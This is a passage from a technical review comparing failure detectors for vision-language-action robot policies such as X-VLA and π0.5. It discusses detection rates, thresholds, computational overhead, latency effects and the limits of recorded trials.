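STAC's results show how misleading a test on one task can be.

| Task | Guessing, X-VLA | STAC, X-VLA | Guessing, π0.5 | STAC, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Drawer | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Cups | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Stack T | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Mixer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

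With X-VLA, STAC appeared almost perfect in Cups but did worse than guessing in the other five tasks. In those five, it detected none of the failures at the threshold that Seligmann and colleagues chose.

A possible cause is the way they set STAC's bandwidth, the distance at which two plans stop counting as similar. They used the median heuristic, which takes the bandwidth from the typical distance between samples. Suppose X-VLA's samples at each moment are almost identical, so that each batch is a tight cluster. If the bandwidth is recalculated for every comparison, it is roughly the squared distance between the two clusters, and the MMD is then

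$$\hat D \approx 1 + 1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 1.26$$

whether the clusters are 1 mm or 10 cm apart. STAC would then add about the same amount at every prediction, even for a robot at rest.

This is a conjecture, but it fits several facts. On the real robot, Seligmann and colleagues needed ACE bins 50 times narrower for X-VLA than for π0.5, which suggests that X-VLA's samples are much closer together. The Cups task has the most varied demonstrations, so its samples probably spread more widely.

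A nearly constant distance could also explain why STAC ranked X-VLA's simulated rollouts almost perfectly. If those rollouts stopped on success, unlike the real ones, such a distance would still separate successes from failures by length. Plotting STAC's distance at each prediction would show whether it is almost constant.

### Results at a fixed threshold

The area under a curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a robot has to use one. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful rollouts per task to set thresholds for ACC and LLMD, each with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how VLA-FAIL performed on the remaining rollouts. The approximate counts are calculated from the reported success rates and accuracies.

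| Task and policy | Failures tested | Successes tested | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 45 | 19 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 33 | 22 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 25 | 42 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 34 | 67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 49 | 36 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 28 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 38 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
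| Stack T, X-VLA | 82 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 69 | 12 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 50 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 29 | 31 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The table leaves out Cups with π0.5 because the paper prints identical results for π0.5 and X-VLA on that task, probably by mistake. Those results fit the ranking results for X-VLA but not those for π0.5.

Some of these rates are based on very few rollouts. X-VLA succeeded in only about 22 Stack T rollouts, 20 of which were used to set the threshold. The true negative rate of 1.00 therefore comes from the remaining two successes and is compatible with an underlying rate as low as 34%.

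Thresholds based on 20 rollouts can also make a detector miss almost all failures. With π0.5, LLMD detected only 3% of failures in Blocks and 1% in Kitchen, so almost all of VLA-FAIL's detections there came from ACC. Seligmann and colleagues point out that a single unusual success can raise the threshold enough to cause this. In Drawer with π0.5, VLA-FAIL instead flagged a third of the successes, although the two 5% targets should limit false alarms to about 10% on average.

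The benefit of combining the two signals is clearest in Stack T with π0.5. ACC detected 35% of failures, LLMD detected 53%, and together they detected 66% with no false alarms on the 12 successes.

VLA-FAIL does not train on failures, but Seligmann and colleagues chose two of ACC's settings by testing different values on the real Cups task and a simulated suite. They also reused 20 successful test rollouts per task to tune ACC, which they acknowledge gives ACC a slight advantage.

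Settings that work in simulation may not work on a real robot. The minimum that protects ACC's score when the robot is nearly still could be 0.001 in simulation, but it had to be 0.01 on the real robot because smaller values amplified noise. Seligmann and colleagues recommend watching the score after a task is finished and raising the minimum until the score stays low.

### The cost of each prediction

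VLA-FAIL adds very little computation. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, it increased the time per prediction from 136 to 139 milliseconds with X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds with π0.5. Memory use rose by less than 0.5%. ACC reuses plans the policy has already made, and LLMD's one extra pass runs in parallel with the policy.

Detectors that sample many chunks are much slower with a VLA. X-VLA's vision-language part takes 17 of the 136 milliseconds and needs to run only once per observation. If generating actions takes most of the other 119 milliseconds, producing 32 chunks one after another would take almost 4 seconds. Generating them in parallel on a graphics card reduces the delay, but Seligmann and colleagues still found STAC, ACE and Diff-DAgger too slow to run in real time. They used 32 draws for Diff-DAgger because they considered the original 512 impractical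 for VLAs.

Agia and colleagues, by contrast, describe STAC's overhead as negligible, even though they sampled up to 256 chunks. Both assessments can be right, because a sampling-based detector's overhead depends mainly on the policy it monitors, and their diffusion policies are far smaller than a VLA.

Detectors that use the policy's embeddings avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues designed their learned scores to run faster than STAC by computing them from the current observation and, for some scores, one planned action chunk. SAFE runs only a one- or two-layer network on embeddings that the VLA has already computed.

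Querying a VLM takes time and costs money. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond in 2024, but newer models may differ. The robot does not have to wait for the response, so a monitor could query the VLM at every prediction, but each query includes all the images since the start of the rollout. In a 24-second Close Box rollout with one image per second, queries after 12 and 24 seconds send 36 images in total. Querying at every prediction, which occurs every 0.8 seconds, would send about 370.

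### The cost of setting up a detector

For the Stack T task, computing LLMD's statistics took 60 to 70 minutes, almost all of it spent running the VLA on its training data. With the same features, RND took 153 minutes and logpZO took 183, because both also have to train a network. Each method needs this setup only once per fine-tuned policy. On average, neither RND nor logpZO beat LLMD in the trade-off between precision and early detection.

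Collecting successful rollouts for the threshold may take more work than the computation. Agia and colleagues tried setting STAC's threshold from the human demonstrations instead, but false alarms increased significantly, so the threshold has to come from the policy's own runs. They attribute the increase to small errors that accumulate even when the policy succeeds and take it into states the demonstrators never visited.

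Robots can sometimes collect failures by themselves. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot reset its own scene and recorded about 2,000 attempts in roughly two hours, but they consider this approach hard to scale. Two hours is not much for a single task, but in many tasks, such as wiping up a spill, the robot has no easy way to restore the scene.

### How delay affects the robot

A slow detector can itself cause failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the delay it adds can disturb the robot's movement and lead it into unfamiliar states.

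Suppose the robot's hand moves at 10 cm per second, and the policy and detector together take one second per prediction. The robot can wait for the result or keep moving.

If the robot waits, it stands still for a second between chunks. The demonstrations probably contain no such pauses. The scene may also change during the pause, for example because a chair keeps rolling or a cloth keeps swinging, so that the new plan no longer fits when the robot starts to execute it.

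If the robot keeps moving along its old plan, the new plan is based on an image from when the hand was 10 cm further back. The new plan's first actions may pull the hand back or make it jerk. The delay could also produce large differences between successive plans, which STAC and ACC treat as signs of failure, so a slow consistency detector could cause false alarms.

Running the detector separately, so that the policy doesn't wait for it, avoids most of the slowdown, but the alarm then comes a second late. The policy may still slow down if both programs share a graphics card.

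### Recorded and live tests

Tests on recorded rollouts don't capture the effects of a detector's delay, because the next observation is the same however long the detector takes. Agia and colleagues ran all their detectors on recordings, including those from the chair task. Seligmann and colleagues used recordings for STAC, ACE and Diff-DAgger because these were too slow to run on the real robot. VLA-FAIL's advantage over these slower detectors may therefore be larger in live use than in these tests.

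Recordings make comparisons fairer because every detector gets the same rollouts, so none benefits from an easier set of failures. Researchers can also test a new detector without running the robot again.

A recording cannot show what would have happened after an alarm. A false alarm may stop a robot that was about to succeed, and when the detector correctly stops a robot that is about to drop a cup, the benefit depends on whether a person or a recovery program can save the cup in time. Only a live test can measure how many more tasks the robot completes, or how much less damage it does, with the detector than without it.

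CycleVLA comes closest to such a test, because its 91% success rate on three real tasks includes the retries that followed its VLM's alarms. Seligmann and colleagues leave for future work a comparable test of VLA-FAIL, in which a person would take over after an alarm.

### From short trials to daily use

The trials in the first table are short attempts at tasks that researchers set up and scored, often in scenes made unfamiliar to produce enough failures. None covers weeks of ordinary work. A robot in daily use would probably fail less often, so false alarms would make up a larger share of its alarms.

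Suppose a robot stacks cups 500 times a day and succeeds 450 times. At the 8% false alarm rate that VLA-FAIL had in Cups with X-VLA, someone would have to respond to 36 false alarms a day, compared with four or five at a 1% rate.

The existing trials are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is at most 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 299 successful rollouts, even with no false alarms. The most successes for any one task and policy in the VLA-FAIL trial is about 160, for Cups with π0.5.

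A longer trial would also have to cover changes that a short one can avoid, such as lighting that varies through the day, gradual camera shift, worn grippers and policy updates. Seligmann and colleagues advise against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety, especially around people. In daily use, the robot would still need protection that works when the detector misses a failure, such as speed and force limits.
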